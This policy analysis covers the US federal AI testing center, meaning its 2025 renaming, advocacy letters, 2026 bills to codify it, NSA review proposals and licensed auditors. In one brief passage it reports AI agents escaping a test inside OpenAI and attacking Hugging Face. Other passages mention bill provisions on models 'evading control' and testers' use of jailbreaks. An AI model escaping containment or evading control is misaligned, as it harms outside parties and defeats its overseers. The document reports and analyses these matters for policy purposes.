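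The White House was also collecting advice for its AI Action Plan that month. Anthropic (2025) made the plainest request: "Preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce." It argued on national security grounds that the government should be able to quickly test any powerful model, foreign or American. In Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious.

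The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed an AI "center of excellence" inside NIST to evaluate models with their developers, write standards and advise other agencies. Under the proposal, the government could create the center by "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" the AI Safety Institute, as long as the work got done. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, told the White House to preserve the institute but refocus it on standards, according to TechTarget.

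Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies would take part voluntarily in exchange for easier access to government contracts and protection from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he described the same exchange in an interview. Three months later, Lutnick gave the renamed center a mandate that matches much of the proposal.

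| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| A single "front door" for companies | Industry's "primary point of contact" |
| Voluntary work on testing | Voluntary agreements |
| Comparison of American AI with adversaries' AI | Included |
| Checks of foreign models for backdoors and malign influence | Included |
| Technical standards for evaluating frontier models | Guidance, and help with voluntary standards |
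| Classified threat information for companies | Not included |
| Protection from liability and state laws | Not included |

Lutnick's list closely resembles OpenAI's text, but that doesn't prove his staff worked from it. Biden had already made the institute the main federal contact for developers in October 2024, and IAPS also asked for a single contact. Lutnick's list omits the item most valuable to OpenAI, an override of state law. He could not have granted that alone, since only Congress can override state law, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

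### The appeals of 2026

By 2026 the new vocabulary was standard. In February, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced their bill to authorize the center. They said it reflected Trump's Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the office, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office. In the endorsements that Young's office collected, Carson wrote of keeping the country "at the forefront of the global AI race." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, came closer to the older argument when he wrote that American leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted." He also asked for further legislation to protect workers and families.

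In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers asked House appropriators to raise NIST's funding for the sake of "American innovation and competitiveness." The word "safety" appears in their letter only in the name of one signer. They still asked for work on interpretability and for "safeguarding the public from harm," so some of the old subject matter remained under other names.

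The signers had changed more than the argument. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all signed the October 2024 letter but did not sign this one, and neither did ITI or the Federation of American Scientists. They may still have been interested, since a large company can ask for money through its own lobbyists.

In OpenAI's July 15 appeal, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models and strengthen the center to do it. He described the office as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump," which gives both parties some credit.

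OpenAI's view of regulation had changed considerably since 2025, when Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states and called them a threat to innovation. He now praised laws in California, New York and Illinois, and wanted Congress to require independent audits and reports of serious incidents. But he still thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A strong center helps OpenAI under either position, because it weakens the argument for each state to build its own testing office.

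On June 26, after press reports that the White House had told the center to stop releasing its assessments, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two of the president's advisers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked them to let the center keep working alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published." He argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited the reports on DeepSeek, which he said help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms."

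The center appears to have published only two assessments since then, both in July and both of Chinese models. This is what we would expect if officials accepted Budd's argument about China and ignored his broader one about research, but no document connects the July reports to his letter.

### What the new argument won and what it cost

The new wording made it easier for Trump's appointees to keep the office, because they didn't have to endorse Biden's reasons for it. The office seems to have gained few new allies in Congress from the change. Young and Cantwell were already sponsoring a bill in 2024, when the office still had "safety" in its name, as were Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, one from each party.

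This had several drawbacks for advocates. For instance, none of the main appeals of March 2025 asked Lutnick or the White House to keep testing for discrimination. The administration might well have refused, but without such a request it could drop the subject and avoid an argument with the office's own defenders.

An office meant to help American companies win also has little reason to publish bad news about them. If the center finds that an American model is easy to misuse, an official can object that the report will help Chinese competitors. Someone who had defended the center as a source of impartial measurement could reply that an office that withholds unwelcome results isn't impartial. That reply would be harder to make for someone who had defended the center only as an aid to competitiveness.

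The security argument has a similar weakness, because it also supports giving the tests to the NSA. Trump's June 2026 order followed that logic, and part of the coalition welcomed it. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) collected comments from IAPS researchers who called the order an important step. They wanted the government to look beyond hacking to chemical, biological and nuclear risks and to automated AI research, and to include models that companies use only internally. They also wanted qualified outside evaluators to share the work, but they did not ask for the center to take the lead.

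Only the advocates' argument about measurement explains why the tests should be done at NIST. ARI made this argument in its April letter, calling NIST "a trusted and impartial leader" with a century of experience in technical standards.

### Objections to the center

Some opponents see the office as an opening for regulation, a suspicion Lutnick expressed when he announced the renaming. Once an agency has an accepted way to measure how dangerous a model is, a legislator can easily write a limit based on it. Supporters have also linked measurement to regulation. Anthropic told the White House that if there is evidence of critical risks, developers "should be required to test their systems," and that the government first needs the capacity to gather such evidence. ARI's April letter called standards and test methods "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework." The suspicion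 therefore has a basis, but Congress would still have to pass the limit, and legislators without good measurements might write a cruder one.

Another complaint is that the center favors large developers. The best evidence is OpenAI's 2025 proposal, because a company with a large policy staff could obtain the proposed liability protection and contracts more easily than a small one. Lehane did propose special help for start-ups. The founders in the AI Innovators Alliance argued that small companies benefit most from common standards, since investors hesitate when nobody can tell a good product from a bad one. Both points can be true, because published standards are available to everyone, while privileges for participants go mostly to companies that can afford to take part. Lutnick's mandate includes the standards but not the privileges, so the complaint applies more to OpenAI's request than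 to the center as it exists.

Critics on the other side think a voluntary office lets a developer announce that the government tested its model, which customers may mistake for government approval. This criticism is stronger now that the center has stopped publishing its assessments, because customers can no longer compare a company's claims with a public report. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models, without a clear role for the government, weakens independent checks. He also thought that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

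For people who want binding limits, the more basic problem is that the center can't stop a release. Several groups that hold this view have still supported it. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, signed the July 2024 letter. These groups see a testing office as a first step, since any binding limit would need someone to check compliance. The risk is that Congress will take that step, consider the problem solved and stop there.

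### Did the campaign save the center?

The campaign has not won its main request, a law establishing the center, and the center's funding hasn't risen. House appropriators proposed an increase a few weeks after ARI's April letter, but they tied part of the increase to chip security, which the letter hadn't mentioned.

NIST dismissed far fewer people in 2025 than it had planned to, but the letters from SIIA and the founders can explain little of that, because NIST had probably already made its decision. According to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025), the dismissals came in the same week as the founders' letter and the week before SIIA's. The campaign may still have had some effect, since Carson's statement came earlier and officials may have heard private complaints. The courts are another possible cause. A federal judge had told the government's personnel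 office to withdraw its instruction to fire probationary employees, and the National Science Foundation took back about half of the people it had dismissed.

The renaming is the better test, because Lutnick could have closed the office and chose to keep it. In July 2025, Anthropic claimed some influence over the Action Plan that followed, writing that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The plan gives the center work that Anthropic had asked for, such as national security evaluations built with other agencies, but Biden had ordered much the same thing the year before.

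Industry demand probably mattered more than the letters. Developers wanted one federal office to deal with, and they kept making agreements with it. Even xAI, which signed neither of the 2024 letters, agreed to testing in 2026. But this demand is hard to separate from advocacy, since OpenAI and Anthropic both used the office and campaigned for it.

Concern about China gave the administration its own reason to keep the center. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and officials who wanted to know how good it was needed people who could test it. Lutnick's list of tasks for the center and the center's published evaluations both reflect this interest in Chinese models.

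The testers already had methods, contacts in the security agencies and agreements with two developers, which helps explain why Lutnick redirected the office instead of building a new one. It explains less well the decision to keep testing at all, because the institute had already lost its director and some officials would have been glad to see the remaining staff leave.

Industry demand and concern about China are also consistent with the narrowing of the office's tasks. The office lost its work on discrimination and synthetic content, even though the 2024 coalition included groups such as Public Knowledge, which works on consumers' rights online. If broad support had saved the office, more of its original program should have survived. The campaign probably made a smaller contribution, by showing Lutnick that both companies and nonprofits would welcome a renamed center and by giving him language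 for keeping it.

The public record doesn't show how much this support mattered. Letters contain only what groups were willing to say openly, and companies also speak to officials in private. Lutnick has explained why he changed the institute but hasn't said whether he considered closing it. Commerce Department emails and drafts from March to May 2025 would show whether his staff took any of the six tasks from the submissions and whether closure was ever an option.

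## What would the bills to codify the center write into law?

The bills of 2026 would require the Commerce Department to run a center that tests AI models. The three House texts would expire after three, five or six years, and all three leave testing voluntary. The House Science Committee unanimously approved one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 25. By early December there was no sign of a floor vote, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

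If that bill had been law since the start of 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could not have closed the center. But of five later events (the renaming, the staff losses, the vacant directorship, the halt in publication and the shift of cyber testing to the NSA), the bill would have prevented only the renaming, and only on paper.

### From the 2024 bills to the 2026 texts

In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of Young and Cantwell's bill by voice vote, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a House bill that year. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The idea survived partly because a bipartisan House task force on AI, which Obernolte co-led, had recommended it, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently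 Establish CAISI*.

Young and Cantwell tried again on February 26, 2026, with the Future of AI Innovation Act, joined by Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. In April, Lieu opened a much longer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), with a section on the center.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a still longer text on June 4, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that it is a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Within two weeks Obernolte also had a short bill about the center alone, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).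 The comparison below uses the short bill's June 16 text, from nine days before the committee voted.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act (February) | American Leadership in AI Act (April) | Great American AI Act draft (June) | AI Security and Innovation Act (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the center | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
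| Main duties | Benchmarks, evaluations, voluntary standards, testbeds with national laboratories | Measurement research, evaluations, support for voluntary standards | 27 duties, including evaluations, standards and licensing outside auditors | Eight duties, including evaluations, agreements with developers and support for standards |
| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats; synthetic content | Reliability, security and safety risks, including misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats; synthetic content; models that evade control | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats; misuse; economic security |
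| Money authorized | No sum in the sponsors' summary | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 |
| Hiring powers | Wider authority to hire technical experts | Two more years of an existing NIST authority | Experts at up to the vice president's salary, with no cap on numbers | The same pay limit, for at most 15 people |
| Director | Not in the sponsors' summary | NIST's director or a designee | Commerce secretary appoints within three months of the center's creation | Commerce secretary appoints within three months of the law's passage |
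| Publication | Not in the sponsors' summary | No duty to publish test results | Must publish summaries of audit findings; no duty to publish test results | Must publish standards; may publish test results |
| Voluntary or binding | Voluntary standards | Voluntary | Voluntary testing; binding reports and audits for large developers | Voluntary |
| Expires after | Not in the sponsors' summary | Six years | Three years | Five years |

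### What the center would have to do

Lieu's bill is the closest to the original institute. It pairs "security, and safety" throughout and calls for research on "demonstrable safety risks that arise from the use and misuse" of AI systems. But its list of activities opens with "may include", so a director could comply without running any evaluations.

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "shall carry out" duties that include evaluating frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and setting up a process for voluntary agreements with developers for both classified and unclassified tests. The firmer "shall" would do more to keep the testing going than the word "safety" would.

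The word "safety" does not appear in Obernolte's short bill. The threats it lists come from computer security and include jailbreaks, data leaks, tampering with a model, and extraction, in which someone copies a model's abilities by questioning it many times. No provision deals specifically with a model that exceeds its instructions on its own. A director could study that under a clause that allows evaluation of "any relevant artificial intelligence system", or as part of the center's work on reliability, but could also ignore it, much as under Lutnick's mandate.

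The June draft goes further on loss of control. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, including by "evading control" of its developer or user. The center would license the outside auditors who judge how well developers manage such risks.

The draft also gives the center work that has little to do with testing frontier models. The center would list occupations that need more training, look for ways to use AI against fraud, and examine weak points in the supply of computer chips. It would again work on detecting and labeling synthetic content, a task it lost in 2025. Obernolte dropped that task from his short bill, although a separate bill would have NIST support research on where digital content comes from. None of the three House texts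 gives the center any work on discrimination.

Senator Young's office describes the senators' bill mainly as a way to speed up innovation. Besides the center, the bill would create testing facilities shared by NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and companies. It would also create prize competitions on subjects ranging from quantum computing to ship propulsion. According to MeriTalk, NIST would also have to develop red teaming and its defensive counterpart, blue teaming. The bill would bar entities under a foreign adversary's control from using NIST's resources.

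All three House texts require someone to "establish" a center, and none mentions the one that already exists. A commerce secretary would presumably declare the existing office to be the new center. But no provision transfers its staff, its test data or its agreements with the five developers. A secretary who opposed the center's work could therefore set up an almost empty office under the statutory name and let the old one decline.

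The texts also differ on where they would put the center. Obernolte's short bill places it inside NIST and lets the secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. The June draft does not place it in NIST, and the summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes the center only as "within the Department of Commerce".

### Authorized money and a doubtful cap

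The sums in these bills are only authorizations, so they are best read as statements of what the sponsors think the center is for. Lieu's $10 million for one year would leave the center at its present size. Obernolte's short bill would double it, with $20 million a year held flat for six years. If the center's costs rose by 3 percent a year, $20 million in 2032 would buy about as much as $17.3 million buys in 2027.

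The short bill authorizes money through fiscal 2032 but expires five years after it becomes law. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, the center's legal basis would have ended in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032.

The draft's $100 million a year is not directly comparable, because it would also pay for running the rules on transparency and auditing. Under the draft, the director could also charge auditors and large developers fees to recover the center's costs, and could spend the fees without waiting for an appropriation. A fee fixed by law is safer to rely on than the donated computing that the center may now receive, because a company can't withdraw the fee after an unwelcome finding. Obernolte left the fees out of his short bill.

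The short bill would let the secretary pay scientists and engineers far more than ordinary federal scales allow. The limit on their number contains what appears to be a drafting error. The text reads, "The Secretary shall appoint not more than 15 personnel under this subsection," but the same subsection also covers the appointment of the center's ordinary officers and employees. Read literally, the cap would apply to everyone, and a center with 20 people would have to shrink.

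Obernolte almost certainly didn't mean that. The existing NIST law has a similar sentence that limits the appointments made under a section about experts, and someone probably adapted it without noticing the difference. The bill has at least one other slip of this kind, in its entry for the table of contents, which still calls the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These errors are easy to fix before a floor vote, but if nobody fixes them, a court or a hostile budget office could apply the cap literally.

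### The committee vote of June 25

The House Science Committee considered the bill along with others on AI and data centers. Members of both parties supported the center, and the vote was unanimous.

Obernolte withdrew his amendment for $100 million a year and another that would have removed the cap on technical experts. According to Roll Call, he acknowledged that the right number of experts wasn't clear yet. So the committee advanced the bill with the cap and $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Chairman Brian Babin promised to work with the sponsors on the funding level to "get that number right".

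The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties accept a federal testing office, but weaker evidence that they agree on what it should do, because the committee avoided contested amendments that day. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a separate bill on data centers if she offered an amendment about the centers' effects on nearby communities. Babin replied that he encourages "robust debate" but that members should not assume an idea will be adopted just because someone offers it.

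### How the draft became the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split up the 269-page Great American AI Act because, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The same article says the Science Committee passed eleven bills in July. *AI* (2026), a legal newsletter from Mondaq, lists ten at the June session, which matches Roll Call's list.

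The draft's rules for developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the same framework. According to the bills' opening lines, Obernolte's short bill is meant to "ensure continued United States leadership" in AI, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* is meant "to provide for Federal oversight" of how companies develop and release frontier models.

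In the split, the center lost its larger role. Under the June draft, the center's director would have licensed auditors and received reports of serious incidents. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act gives both jobs to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, along with the power to write rules.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill never mentions the center and creates the new office with a single line in the definitions. The bill authorizes no money or special hiring powers for the office. The under secretary would have 180 days from the bill's passage to write the main regulations while also finding staff. The author is also pessimistic about the center, citing the recent departures of its director, Chris Fall, and of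 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, but doubts that starting a new office would be an improvement.

There is a reasonable case for keeping testing separate from enforcement, because developers may share more with testers who can't punish them. The June draft combined the two awkwardly. It barred any government from regulating a company using information the company had given the center, but it also instructed the center's director to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general.

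Separate offices would have a similar problem, because Obernolte's short bill contains the same bar on regulatory use. If both bills became law and the center's staff found a grave danger in an unreleased model, the finding would be the center's own but would depend on access the developer had volunteered. Lawyers would have to work out whether the new under secretary could act on it, even though speed mattered.

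### Where the bills stood in early December

- **Future of AI Innovation Act.** There is no sign that a Senate committee has voted on it since February.
- **American Leadership in AI Act.** There is no sign of a vote on this one either, though several of its sections on education and fraud reappear in the June draft under the same headings.
- **Great American AI Act.** Obernolte and Trahan never introduced it as a single bill.
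- **AI Security and Innovation Act.** The Science Committee approved it, and it was waiting for a vote of the full House.
- **FRONTIER Act.** House leaders sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could be combined into one bill for a House vote in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet." He and 106 other House Democrats had just asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

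Recombining the bills could cause the section on the center to fail over a dispute unrelated to testing. That section has almost no opponents on its own, but it would be packaged with the most contested part of the June draft, which would block states from regulating how companies build AI models. The block would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also no longer agree on the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would preserve stricter state laws.

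### Could the defense bill carry it?

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, and members often attach other measures to it. The center's supporters have a direct precedent for this route, because the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which all three House texts would amend, became law as one division of a defense bill.

There is no sign that this year's defense bill includes the center. The AI provision described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Defense Department. The House passed its version of the bill 219 to 206 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version.

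By early December, House and Senate leaders were settling a joint text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that they had agreed to attach three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't mention the center. Leaders had yet to release the final text, so a late addition was possible, but the chip bills had needed approval from leaders in both chambers and the relevant committee chairs. Nobody had reported similar negotiations over the center.

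### A new Congress

Bills not enacted by the end of a Congress expire, so supporters will have to reintroduce them in January under new numbers. The unanimous committee vote will then have no legal force, but it may still have some political value, because members who voted yes in June would have to explain a change of mind.

Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats for Democrats and 173 for Republicans, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Cantwell, who sponsored the senators' bill, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which makes her the natural candidate to lead it. New committee chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas, which could force the Commerce Department to answer questions it has so far ignored about the center.

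Democrats' majorities are still too small to pass a contested law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 67 senators and, if every House member voted, 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

Trump might not veto a narrow bill. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the House in January that codifying the center was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", provided that the center concentrated on standards. But Kratsios said this before Trump gave the NSA the lead on cyber testing, and Trump might object to a bill that tried to reverse that decision.

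The other risk to the center is that the new majority will want something bigger. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a long list of competing proposals. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models, which could build on the center. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal agency to protect the public. Supporters of a new agency may see little point in first voting for a voluntary office with $20 million.

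Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. The most useful new group for the center may be the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started in November with leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members. It plans to help write AI bills, but a caucus can't vote to send a bill to the House floor.

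### Would the House bill have prevented what happened?

If Congress had passed the text of the AI Security and Innovation Act just before Trump took office in January 2025, the results for the five events would have been as follows.

Under the bill, the office is "to be known as" the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Had that already been law, neither Lutnick in 2025 nor anyone in 2026 could have legally changed the name without Congress. Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" would not have changed it either, because the order applies to non-statutory documents.

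A statutory name would have prevented a legal change of name, but officials might have used another name anyway. The administration began calling the Defense Department the Department of War before the House voted in July to make that title official.

The change of mission matters more than the change of name. If the bill had been law, Lutnick would have had to keep the tests on cyber, chemical and biological risks, which he kept anyway. He could still have dropped the work on discrimination and synthetic content, because the bill doesn't mention either. He might also have been able to add the campaign against foreign regulation by arguing that it served American leadership, one of the center's purposes under the bill.

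Under the bill, the secretary "may" appoint the staff he considers necessary. The bill sets no minimum number and gives nobody extra protection against dismissal, so it would not have stopped NIST from threatening probationary employees in 2025 or the White House from borrowing the center's officials.

Higher pay might have persuaded a few specialists to stay. The bill would also have required the secretary to report staffing gaps to two congressional committees every year. These reports would have informed Congress of the problem, but the secretary who caused the losses would have written them.

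**The vacant directorship.** The bill would require the secretary to appoint a director within three months of its passage, but it sets no time limit for replacing a director who leaves. If the bill had passed in January 2025, the deadline would have run out in April 2025, a year before the White House asked the new director to resign within days.

The director would also have no fixed term and no protection against removal, and would not need Senate confirmation. The secretary could give the job to NIST's director on top of his existing one. Lieu's bill would put NIST's director or a designee in charge by default, so the post would rarely be empty, but the center might never have a full-time head.

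If Congress passed Obernolte's text now, the deadline would be more useful, because it would force a choice within three months.

**The publication halt.** The bill says the director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". A White House official who told the center to stop publishing would therefore at least be intruding on the director's legal authority. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss at any time would be unlikely to insist on publishing, and an acting director who also runs NIST would have even more to lose.

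The bill would require the center to publish standards and guidance, which it kept publishing in 2026 anyway, but would leave test reports optional.

Almost all the center's recent reports are about Chinese models, and the bill's confidentiality clause could make the public record more lopsided by giving that pattern a legal basis. Information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could release it only with the developer's consent. An American company could therefore block publication of many details about its model. A Chinese company would have no such veto if the center had simply downloaded its published weights, because the company would not have given the center any information.

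Lieu's bill would have helped a little more here. It requires the center to follow the government's scientific integrity rules and to let staff report violations anonymously, so an employee who thought officials had buried a finding for political reasons would have had somewhere to complain. But the bill relies on policies that the Commerce Department writes for itself, and in August the department removed its explicit bans on political interference.

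The bill would have required the center to evaluate frontier models and offer developers agreements covering cyber risks, without barring other agencies from doing the same. Trump could still have shifted cyber testing to the NSA by telling it to build a classified benchmark and set the threshold for special review.

The bill would have given the center a larger role in AI policy. Its director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and may send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Trump's June 2026 order gave NIST only a consulting role. The administration might have argued that the provision did not apply because the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments were running the process, not the president's office. If that argument had failed, the center could have objected to the threshold but not changed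 it.

The bill would also have created a second definition of a dangerous model. The center would have had 180 days to publish its criteria for a "covered frontier system", so developers would have known them in advance, whereas the NSA's test for a "covered frontier model" remains secret. Developers could still have chosen to deal with either office or neither.

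## Should testing stay voluntary, and who else could do it?

The center's testing is voluntary, and none of its five partner companies is publicly known to have refused it. The case for making testing mandatory rests more on what a company can quietly withhold, and on the government's decision in June 2026 to restrict two companies' models without a law written for that purpose. Other bodies could do part of the work, but none has everything it requires: security clearances, independence, enough staff and a right to see models before release.

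### What voluntary access depends on

Outside evaluators' access to AI models depends partly on companies' goodwill. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Trump's June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. In September he offered a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment, but a new chief executive at either company could drop it.

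Companies also cooperate because they get useful findings back, such as the flaws the center discovered in ChatGPT Agent. This motive lasts only as long as federal testers can find problems that a company's own, better-paid staff can't.

Since June, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, companies' strongest motive for accepting voluntary testing has probably been fear of something worse. A company that saw this happen to a competitor will want the center on its side. But fear motivates companies only while the threat is believable, and it gives them a reason to appear cooperative, not necessarily to tell testers where to look.

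### Mandatory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, and the NSA would review the models.

A review would go as follows:

1. Before it first releases a covered model, or a substantially modified version, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
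2. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can extend the review once, by another 30 days.
3. The NSA makes recommendations, and the developer generally has to carry them out before release.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

The last step protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also makes the bill's effect depend on staffing. If developers submitted 30 new or modified models a year and each review occupied one team for 45 days, two teams could finish about 16 reviews, and the other 14 models could be released unreviewed. An overstretched agency might also issue broad, cautious recommendations on the last day to keep a model from being released by default.

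The bill largely fails to address two of this year's problems. The reviews concern what a model can do, so they could miss a model that attacks people without being asked to. They also take place when a model is about to be released, which would have been too late to stop the agents that escaped from a test inside OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face in July.

Gottheimer's bill will expire when this Congress ends in January, less than eight weeks after he introduced it. But he is a founding co-chair of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, and has said he wants to start the next Congress with national security and critical infrastructure.

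Other members of Congress have proposed different reviewers. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making testing mandatory and placing it in the Energy Department. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would need an exception for testers, because the center and the UK institute both use jailbreaks to measure how well safeguards hold. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January, which would put an advocate of NIST-led testing in charge of the committee that oversees the NSA.

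### Licensed private auditors

The FRONTIER Act of Representatives Obernolte and Trahan relies on private auditors called independent verification organizations. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework.

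The duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the general threshold in Biden's revoked order. The under secretary who runs the program could raise this threshold but not lower it. That is an odd choice, because training methods keep getting more efficient, so future models below the threshold may be as capable as today's models above it.

The auditor's job would be broader than testing. According to the bill text posted by Trahan's office, the auditor would judge the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and protections, including for models used only internally. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the auditor would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for a softer version first. The company would then have 14 days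 to tell the auditor what it plans to fix, and the auditor would have seven days to say whether that is enough. A redacted version of the report would become public within 30 days.

The standard that auditors would apply is much harder to measure than the timetable suggests. A developer passes if its protections ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, that means

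expected benefit > *p* × *D*,

where *p* is the probability of a disaster and *D* is the damage it would do. Take a model with an expected benefit of $2 billion and a possible disaster costing $100 billion. If *p* is 1 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If *p* is 3 percent, the expected loss is $3 billion and it fails. No existing test can tell 1 percent from 3 percent for an event that has never happened. Two honest auditors could easily disagree, and a company would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one.

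The bill has some defenses against this. Auditors would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check an auditor's findings. The under secretary would also have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This rule penalizes carelessness, but the exception gives auditors a reason to list every conceivable weakness.

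Auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Most firms might otherwise refuse the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity would leave auditors with little incentive to be careful other than the risk of losing their license.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build "a competitive marketplace" of verifiers. That market would take time to appear. The under secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once the first suitable auditor is licensed, developers would have a year to hire one. If the act became law in January 2027, a company might not have an auditor in place until mid-2028 or later. The sponsors seem unsure about the market, since they would have the Government Accountability Office report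 every year on how many auditors exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

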